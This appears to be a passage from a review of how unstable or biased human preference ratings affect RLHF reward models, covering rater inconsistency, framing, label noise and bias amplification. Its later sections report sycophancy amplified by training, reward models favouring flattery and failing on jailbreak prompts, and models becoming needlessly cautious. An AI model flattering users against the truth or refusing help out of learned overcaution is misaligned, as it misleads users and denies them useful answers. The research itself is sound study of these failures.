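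The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem, because four of the seven pairs of prompts used to calculate it were not meant to receive equal ratings. Going by the definitions in the appendix, 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from raters who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues classify these responses as consistent in their later analysis.

### The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

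The clearest evidence of instability comes from PRISM pairs with identical text. Of the 136 pairs, 65 had the same prompt and answer, word for word, and 44 of these also came from the same model. Ratings in those 44 cases differed by 15 to 90 points. In the most striking case, a participant said hello, the model greeted them warmly and asked how it could help, and the participant rated this same reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

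Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into their four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | The greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 |
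| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a view on people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

The neutral reply on Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suppose the rater noticed a different side of it each time. They could think of no similar reason to like a greeting more one time than another, so they classed the greeting as a case of non-attitude.

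The 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among raters, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their differing scores. They acknowledge that this selection rules out any estimate for consistent answers. They also don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. If there were 60 exact repeats in all, the 44 would be strong evidence of inconsistency, but if there were 600, they would be a small minority.

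The sample also leans towards small talk, because language models seldom produce the same long answer twice, so exact repeats tend to be short and formulaic. Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, 8 were factual, and only 4 involved contested values. The test therefore provides very little evidence about value-laden judgments, which concern Ghafouri and colleagues most.

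The researchers coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether several standards of judgment could conflict, and whether a stable preference was plausible. They then classified the case by judgment, weighing these codes without a fixed rule. They classed all 18 generic exchanges and seven of the eight factual ones as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. Ghafouri and colleagues take this association as evidence for their categories, but the evidence is partly circular because they had used the type of content to decide whether a preference was plausible. Some of their decisions are also debatable. For example, they classed an accurate answer about geocaching, rated 89 and 15, as a non-attitude, although their coding guide gives geocaching as an example of a subject on which someone might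 have a weak preference for more or less detail.

PRISM's slider may explain some of the differences more simply. Kirk and colleagues found that scores clustered at exactly 50, which they attribute to people not moving the slider. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, including the greeting, have a score of exactly 50. Some repeats may have appeared side by side, since later turns showed two answers from the same model. A participant who saw the same text twice might well have moved the slider for only one copy.

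The other answers on the screen might explain why the greeting received both 10 and 100. Participants rated several answers together, and their scores decided which model they would talk to next. A plain greeting could deserve a low score beside three livelier ones and a high score beside three that made no sense. In that case the participant did have a preference among the greetings shown, and it would be a mistake to treat the scores as absolute.

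PRISM also allows a rough check of consistency across questions. Before the conversations, participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as safety, creativity and factual accuracy. Afterwards they rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. Participants may not have known beforehand what they would care about when choosing. But Kirk and colleagues point out that someone who values safety may also have had conversations in which it never came up.

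### Similar prompts, different harm ratings

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They found seven suitable pairs and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for these three, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

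| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm rating, first prompt | Mean harm rating, second prompt | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to the technical wording, since both prompts are requests for help with the same dangerous act. But the first prompt also scored 15 points higher on average, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which could sound like an engineering goal.

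Li and colleagues took existing prompts, had a language model write 11 variants of each, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two variants of any original. Two very similar prompts in the final set may therefore be variants that were meant to differ in harm, which is another reason for caution. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other people might disagree.

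The pair about finding weaknesses in an app is better evidence of inconsistency. The average ratings are almost identical, so the raters as a group saw no difference in harm, yet more than a fifth of them changed their ratings by more than 30 points. Shifts in opposite directions must have largely cancelled out in the averages.

For the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues decided in advance which prompt should count as more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 cases, raters rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave a story about children tormenting a stray cat 100 and a more graphic version 6, which is hard to explain except as a slip or an arbitrary answer. Other reversals are easier to defend. In one pair, both prompts ask about household objects that people use to injure themselves, and one adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues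 expected this addition to lower the rating, but a rater could suspect that the user is lying.

Seven pairs are too few to support a general rate, but they show that the rate depends heavily on the prompt, ranging from one rater in 20 for a harmless question to nearly one in four for a technical and dangerous one.

### Repeated labelling in other language tasks

Researchers who label texts for language technology have measured self-agreement more directly by having the same person label the same text again. These labels are judgments about a text rather than statements of taste, so they are closer to harm ratings than to a user's style preferences.

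*Correction as Annotation* (2026) shows how high self-agreement can be. A specialist in Latin grammar labelled phrases in medieval documents, then labelled the same phrases when they recurred weeks or months later, without a record of the earlier decisions. The earlier and later labels matched for 99.3% of parts of speech and for every decision about which word another word depended on. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit, because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

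Agreement was much lower in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where people identified techniques of social influence in texts. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Raters' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, and their agreement with one another was about 0.32. Disagreement relative to chance (1 minus alpha) was therefore 0.56 within a person and about 0.68 between people. On this rough comparison, raters disagreed with their earlier selves about four fifths as much as they disagreed with each other. Much of what looks like a difference of opinion between two raters could therefore appear if one of them did the task twice.

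The raters had labelled many other texts between the two rounds, so some of this change may reflect improvement at the task rather than error.

Labels can also change in a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven causal functions, then do it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed much the same sequence, shifted by one step. A formula that counts exact matches would count each shifted label as a disagreement, although the expert's overall reading had hardly changed. The study covered only one reader and three texts, but it illustrates how a low consistency score can exaggerate how unstable a person's view is.

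### Could the raters simply have been careless?

Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings than any theory of preferences. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average and the PluriHarms task took 65, long enough for participants to get bored. Bored raters who have firm opinions could give the same scores as attentive raters who don't. If inattention were the main cause, developers could remove careless raters and trust the rest.

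Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. The attention checks in PluriHarms support this only weakly. Li and colleagues placed two of the checks in a questionnaire about moral values that participants completed before rating any prompts, so passing those two doesn't show that someone was still reading carefully at the hundredth prompt.

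The clear cases are more persuasive evidence. The same people rated all the prompts in random order, so lapses should have affected every pair. Only 5% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on the Goldman Sachs questions, compared with 22% and 24% on the other two equivalent pairs. If 5% is roughly the effect of lapses, most of the large differences on the harder pairs have another cause. The comparison is imperfect because someone who skims can still see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless, but a technical request needs closer reading.

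Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for a distinct group of bad raters, using a ratio they later apply to harm verdicts. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of an equally large random sample of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Most people's average ratio was below 1, and the ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of unreliable people. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios.

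These results are evidence against blaming the problem on a few careless raters. But the ratio is a poor measure of care. Prompts on a single theme can range from mild to severe, so an attentive rater who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives every privacy prompt a 60.

Carelessness is most plausible for the PRISM greetings, where there was little to read and an untouched slider recorded a 50. It is less plausible for the study of social influence, where people spent about six minutes on each text. Expertise seems to have helped in that study, but even the experts often changed their labels. Their alpha with their own earlier labels was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for non-experts.

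## Does the way of asking change what raters say?

Researchers have shifted people's judgments by rewording the question, changing what people believe about an AI system, and telling them that their answers will train it. Most of these experiments used driving or bargaining games, where researchers can calculate what each choice is worth. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used real chatbot answers, but tested whether raters know afterwards which answer they chose.

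### Explaining a choice they had not made

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site where researchers hire participants online. Each person saw 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They read the context, compared the two responses side by side and picked the better one. For half of the choices, a new page then showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for an explanation. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected.

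Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went unchallenged, close to the rate in the original experiments with photographs of faces. Wu notes that people noticed more of the changes when an earlier experiment reversed their answers to moral questions, catching between a third and a half at once. They presumably had firmer views on morality than people have on two chatbot responses they have just read.

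In 42 cases (21%), people justified the swapped response with details from it. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 69 cases (34.5%), the explanation fitted the response the participant had chosen, not the one on the screen. The remaining 71 explanations (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either.

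Among the explanations that showed no suspicion of a swap, Wu could trace 111 to a response, and 62% of those matched the original choice. The participants who wrote them seem to have remembered their reasons, and may have written them down without rereading the text. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine others described the swaps only in the final questionnaire. Those nine may not have realised until the questionnaire made them think about it, or they may have taken the swap for a fault in the website and carried on.

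Wu argues that silent awareness makes no difference to training, because rating platforms record only the choice. But the software recorded each choice before the swap, and ordinary data collection involves no swap. The 91% figure measures memory and self-monitoring, not the share of preference labels that are wrong. To test whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future research.

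The result casts doubt on asking raters for written reasons as a way to catch accidental clicks on the wrong response. Most of Wu's participants would have let the mistake stand. They might even have come to prefer the wrong response. In earlier studies that Wu cites, swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices, though Wu's own experiment did not test for this.

Wu also compared participants' original choices with the labels already in the dataset, and they agreed only 56.1% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its raters about 63% of the time. Suppose every pair has one better response, and that Wu's participants and the original raters each pick it with probability $p$, making independent errors. They then agree with probability

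$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 56.1% implies that $p$ is about 0.67, so each group would be picking the worse response about a third of the time. Wu takes this figure as a sign that many labels may be unstable, but it measures agreement between different people, not whether the same people would repeat their choices. Stable but different tastes could therefore also produce it. The two groups may also have answered different questions, since HH-RLHF covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Wu's participants picked the better response.

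### Changing the question in a driving game

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how they asked people for their preferences. Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths that began in the same place.

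People could judge such paths by at least two rules. One is to count the points earned so far, which researchers call partial return. The other is to add to that count the most points the vehicle could still earn from where the path ends. This favours the path with less regret, meaning the one that gave up fewer points compared with the best possible driving. Each rule gives a preference model, a formula for how people choose. Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, with the points counted under the rule in place of a reward model's score.

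Suppose the destination is six moves away. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. Path B goes three moves towards the destination and finds no coins, for a score of −3. Someone who judges by the points earned so far prefers A. Someone who looks ahead prefers B, because the vehicle on path B can finish with 44 points, while the one on path A is now nine moves from the destination and can finish with at most 40. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will therefore be wrong about what the person wants.

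Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit one rule or the other. Some participants saw the relevant numbers next to each path. Others learned to calculate the numbers, practised with feedback and then answered a question that named the quantity. A third group received only a reworded question. The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, compared with a control group that had no help.

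| What changed | Intended rule | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown on screen | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers shown on screen | Best possible final score | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Best possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Best possible final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |
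| Question only | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Best possible final score | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control group for the reworded questions answered "Which path do you prefer?" When the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead, about ten more choices in every hundred matched the points-so-far rule. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no clear difference, probably because most people were already looking ahead.

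Training people to look ahead also failed to carry over to a second game, with a spaceship and different scoring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue, and these participants did report more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned the simpler rule. But the control group's choices already matched the look-ahead rule 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers worded one question to make people judge paths by their outcomes and another to make them judge the quality of the decisions. Neither wording had a significant effect in the intended direction. The outcome question instead made people's choices fit the decision-quality rule significantly better.

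The groups that saw the numbers on screen had about 40 people each, so those results are fairly solid. But a developer could not use the on-screen numbers method, because it requires knowing what people value before asking them. The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Each person made about 50 choices, and the statistical tests treated these largely as separate evidence, even though one or two unusual participants could have produced much of a ten-point difference.

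Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value, which is plausible in a game where the researchers set the points. But people trained to count the points scored so far gave 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better. Those trained to look ahead gave 6.3. Both groups followed their rule about equally often, so training had made one group apply a standard they only partly accepted. A rater trained to count the sources in a chatbot's answers could apply that rule just as consistently without caring much about sources.

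The percentages don't transfer directly to chatbots. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most preference-based training of language models compares single responses, where the competing rules give mostly the same results. The results differ when people judge a long series of actions, such as when a rater compares a coding agent that skipped its tests and got lucky with one that worked carefully and ran out of time.

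### Judging the system behind the answer

People's choices may also depend on their opinion of the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a simulated self-driving car in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the traffic laws and overtook safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and left less room for error.

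People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there are no ties, a delta of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time.

The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. Dandekar and colleagues analysed 138 of those, using only answers given with extremely high confidence. If the videos also affected how confident people felt, the remaining answers may not be comparable between groups.

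It can be sensible to change an answer in this way. Suppose raters choose between a safe route worth 0 points and a risky one that gains 10 points if the car drives well and loses 10 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks the car has a 70% chance of success values the risky route at 4 points, while one who thinks the chance is 40% values it at −2. Both want the same outcome, but they choose differently because they disagree about how likely the car is to succeed. The new wording in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, by contrast, gave people no new information.

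The training data contain only the choice, so a reward model can encode distrust of the car as a dislike of speed. Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about a system's known limitations and show them its recent behaviour. They also simulated raters with different beliefs about how often an agent made random moves. Training usually worked best when the belief was accurate, but when an agent moved at random 10% of the time, training with raters who assumed it never did gave a higher average score (3.1) than training with raters who assumed the correct rate (1.5).

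A similar effect could occur with text. A rater who expects a chatbot to invent medical facts may prefer a short reply that sends the user to a doctor, but may want a full explanation from a system they trust. Training a better model on preferences collected when models made more mistakes could then make it needlessly cautious.

### Answering to teach the system

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied what people do when they know they are training a machine. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. Some of them knew that their choices would train an AI system they would play against later. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than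 people who had heard nothing about training.

Participants may have rejected unfair offers out of self-interest, since a fairer system would offer them more in the next session. In a second experiment, some participants therefore learned that only other people would face the system they trained. They still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people training a system for themselves. Rejecting an offer cost them very little, because participants received only 5% of their winnings from one round.

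*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found this change in behaviour in five experiments, and it can outlast the training. When the researchers invited people back and told them their answers would no longer train anything, those who had trained the AI system kept playing in the new way.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, then had people train a system that would respond to offers instead of making them. Participants who only wanted money should have accepted low offers, to collect the cash and to teach the system to accept low offers from them later. But participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation when training AI. However, someone could also decide after careful thought that fairness was worth giving up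 a few cents.

Both ways of playing may be genuine, because people can have one view of what they would accept for themselves and another of how a machine should treat everybody. In Coyne's terms, a rater who represents the public should probably answer from the second view, but personalisation needs the first. For example, a user who enjoys blunt replies may mark one down so that the chatbot doesn't learn to be rude to other people, and then receive gentler replies than they wanted.

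These experiments don't show how large the effect is when people rate text. In the ultimatum game, an even split is an obvious standard of fairness, but raters have no equivalent standard for many chatbot answers. Professional raters also generally know that they are training a system, so their data contain no ratings from before they knew.

### Is RLHF a survey?

Survey researchers would recognise most of these problems. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments, and that it is also content moderation, because those judgments determine what the system may say. They think it falls short of established survey standards on construct validity, the definition of the population, aggregation and interpretation.

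A question has construct validity if it measures what the researcher says it measures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which raters had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and interpreted them differently.

Defining the population means stating whom the respondents represent. Wu's participants were fluent English speakers with desktop computers and approval ratings of at least 95% on Prolific. That is reasonable for an experiment on memory, but a developer who recruited raters the same way could not claim that they represent the public.

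D'Alonzo and colleagues object that developers filter out disagreements or collapse them into one signal, and that they tell raters in advance what good behaviour is. They say the resulting preferences are "neither free-form nor pluralistic", even though many people describe RLHF as a way of aligning models with human values.

This criticism seems to conflict with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' advice that developers train raters more, but the right amount of instruction depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. Detailed instructions help raters apply a company's policy, but distort their answers if they are supposed to represent the public. The problem arises when a developer instructs raters as moderators and then presents the results as a survey of human values.

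Outsiders often cannot tell which of these a company has done. D'Alonzo and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for anyone to judge properly how well it reflects a range of views. To tell what raters were asked, a reader needs at least the wording of the question and the accompanying instructions. In the driving game, a reader who saw only the choices could not have known that one group was asked about preferences and another about immediate outcomes.

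## What does a reward model learn from constructed answers?

The data used to train a reward model record only which answer a rater chose, so a guess counts as much as a considered judgment. The harm from guesses depends on whether they split evenly between the two answers or favour one.

### Tossing a coin or following a cue

Suppose raters compare answers A and B. A share $q$ of them have no view, and the rest choose A nine times in ten. If the raters without a view toss a coin, A's share of the choices is

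$$P(A) = 0.9(1-q) + 0.5q = 0.9 - 0.4q$$

When $q$ is 0.4, A wins 74% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is $\ln\big(P(A)/(1-P(A))\big)$, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, as it would for any $q$ below 1.

Now suppose the raters without a view go by something easy to notice, such as length, and B is the longer answer. If they choose B eight times in ten, then

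$$P(A) = 0.9(1-q) + 0.2q = 0.9 - 0.7q$$

When $q$ is 0.4, A wins 62% of comparisons and the gap is 0.49. Once $q$ passes about 0.57, B wins most comparisons and the reward model wrongly ranks B above A, even though the raters with a view still choose A 90% of the time.

| Raters with no view | A wins if they toss a coin | Gap | A wins if they follow the cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 2.20 |
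| 20% | 82% | 1.52 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 74% | 1.05 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 60% | 66% | 0.66 | 48% | −0.08 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.32 | 34% | −0.66 |

The same arithmetic applies to raters who construct a preference on the spot, if the task makes the same consideration prominent for all of them.

Collecting more comparisons helps only when the guesses split evenly between A and B. If 40% of raters guess at random, a majority of five raters wrongly picks B about 11% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so less than 1% of the time. If 70% of raters follow the cue, A wins only 41% of comparisons, and more data makes the wrong ranking more likely. A majority of five raters would still pick A about a third of the time, but a majority of 101 would do so only about 3% of the time.

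Averaging across raters doesn't remove a bias they share, even if each rater works alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that distressing work could cause such a bias by shifting many raters' judgments in the same direction for a long period. They have no data on whether this happens.

Random guessing also causes a problem, because more data restores the ranking of the answers but not the size of the reward gap between them. If 40% of raters choose at random, no answer can win more than 80% of comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.39. The share of guessers may also vary from pair to pair. If 80% of raters guess on one pair and the others choose A nine times in ten, the gap is 0.32. On another pair, where everyone has a view but only 65% favour A, the gap is 0.62. The reward model would learn a larger gap for the second pair, mainly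 because more raters had an opinion about it.

### Which cues do raters follow?

Raters favour some features that are easy to see. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 identified raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters preferred it about 73% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

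Neither figure shows that raters lacked a view, because a longer or better organised answer may be better. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score it higher (0.36).

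The reward model apparently learned to rely on these features more than people do. The comparison is inexact because the people who judged the rewritten answers were not the ones who rated the training data.

### The same win rate from different populations

A developer who knew $q$ could allow for it, but one choice from each anonymous rater is not enough to determine $q$. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for the case where raters without a view toss a fair coin. If A wins 74% of comparisons, the share with no view could be anything from zero to 52%. If it is zero, 74% of raters firmly want A and 26% firmly want B. If it is 52%, the other 48% firmly want A, and half of the coin tosses also come up A.

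The two populations produce identical data, however large the sample. But a developer could reasonably train different models for different users in the first population, while nobody in the second wants B.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking some raters the same question again and allowing some to abstain would let a developer distinguish real views from guesses. Their proof assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so someone who tossed a coin and later repeated the result from memory would look like someone with a firm view. If the guesses lean towards one answer by an unknown amount, the developer can't even tell which answer the raters with a view prefer.

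### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the effect of bad labels, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

In Wu's experiment, flipping 16.3% of labels halved the average reward margin for the smaller model, and flipping 32.6% halved it for the larger one, according to a curve fitted to the results. Random guessing flips a label only half the time, so these rates correspond to guessing on about 33% and 65% of comparisons.

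Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranked the same way as the original raters, fell only slightly at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The coin-tossing example predicts this difference between margin and accuracy, because evenly split guesses shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher.

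Other experiments had similar results. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy changed little until 30–40% of labels were wrong, while the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, which was close to its score without the added noise.

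These accuracy figures may be falsely reassuring, because reward models are used to choose among new outputs. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The model trained on the original labels then scored these picks. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. Yet every model's own scores rose as it chose from more candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that raising the share of flipped labels by 10% can cut a trained model's win rate by 30%.

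Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. The signal largely survived when the flipped pairs had the largest margins, but almost disappeared when they were the closest pairs. In the second case, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 20% when the flipped labels were chosen at random. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. This is worrying because people seem most likely to guess on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, and guessing would reverse only about half.

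Wu imposed all of these flips and did not base their number or pattern on the study in which people overlooked swapped answers. HH-RLHF also contained an unknown number of errors before the flips were added. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. If both groups made independent errors equally often, the same agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%.

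### Context missing from the data

Length is visible in the answer, but many other influences on a rater are not recorded in the training data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these influences hidden context. The term covers who the rater was, which criterion they applied and any passing state of mind that affected the choice. It would also cover the considerations that happened to come to mind while the rater constructed a preference.

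A reward model has to give each answer one score, so it averages over the hidden context in some way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, this ranking matches the ranking by people's average utility. If it affects some answers more than others, the two rankings can differ, and no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the averages.

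Borda count can behave oddly, as an example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) illustrates. Two equally large groups of raters value three answers as follows:

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If raters compare only answers 1 and 2, answer 2 wins narrowly, with 50.2% of the choices. When answer 3 is added to the comparisons, answer 1 beats it 86% of the time and answer 2 only 63%, because the first group likes answer 2 even less than answer 3. Answer 1 now has the higher Borda count and the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about answers 1 and 2. The groups could also be two moods or two wordings that affect the same people on different days.

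In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them doesn't get the criterion as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this data on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on the combined data.

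The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where the hidden context matters a lot. When they ranked answers by average score, these models did slightly worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range instead, the better version preferred harmful answers only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. However, a wide range can come from raters with opposed values or from raters who guess, and the range alone doesn't show which.

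### How training enlarges a bias

A reward model with a slight bias can produce an AI model with a strong one. If the training described earlier reaches its optimum, the odds that the AI model gives A and not B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is again the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. When 40% of raters follow the length cue, the gap of 0.49 is still enough to make the trained model choose A over B more than 99% of the time. When 70% follow it, the gap is −0.36 and the model chooses A less than 3% of the time. With a penalty this weak, the model's choice depends almost entirely on the sign of the gap rather than its size.

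Ferrara and colleagues produced this effect with simulated raters. They signed every answer in a dataset with a first name associated with a gender and an ethnicity, and biased the 60 raters towards some of the names. When two answers differed only in the ethnicity their names suggested, the one with the favoured kind of name won about 67% of the time. The starting model used each kind about equally often, but after DPO, a small model signed with the favoured kind 99% of the time.

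Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same mathematics to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is false. They prove that light training makes a model more sycophantic if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average if the log-odds of raters choosing them are positive on average.

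Raters can therefore favour agreement in most comparisons without causing the problem. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The average log-odds are

$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$$

The one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, at least while training is light. Heavier training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse the result.

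Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the size of the problem depends on which questions users ask.

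Shapira and colleagues measured finished reward models, not the choices used to train them, so their experiment does not establish that raters caused the bias towards agreement. They cite earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. People may have a stable preference for being agreed with, so removing every rating that was a guess would not necessarily remove the flattery.

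### Can the method absorb unstable answers?

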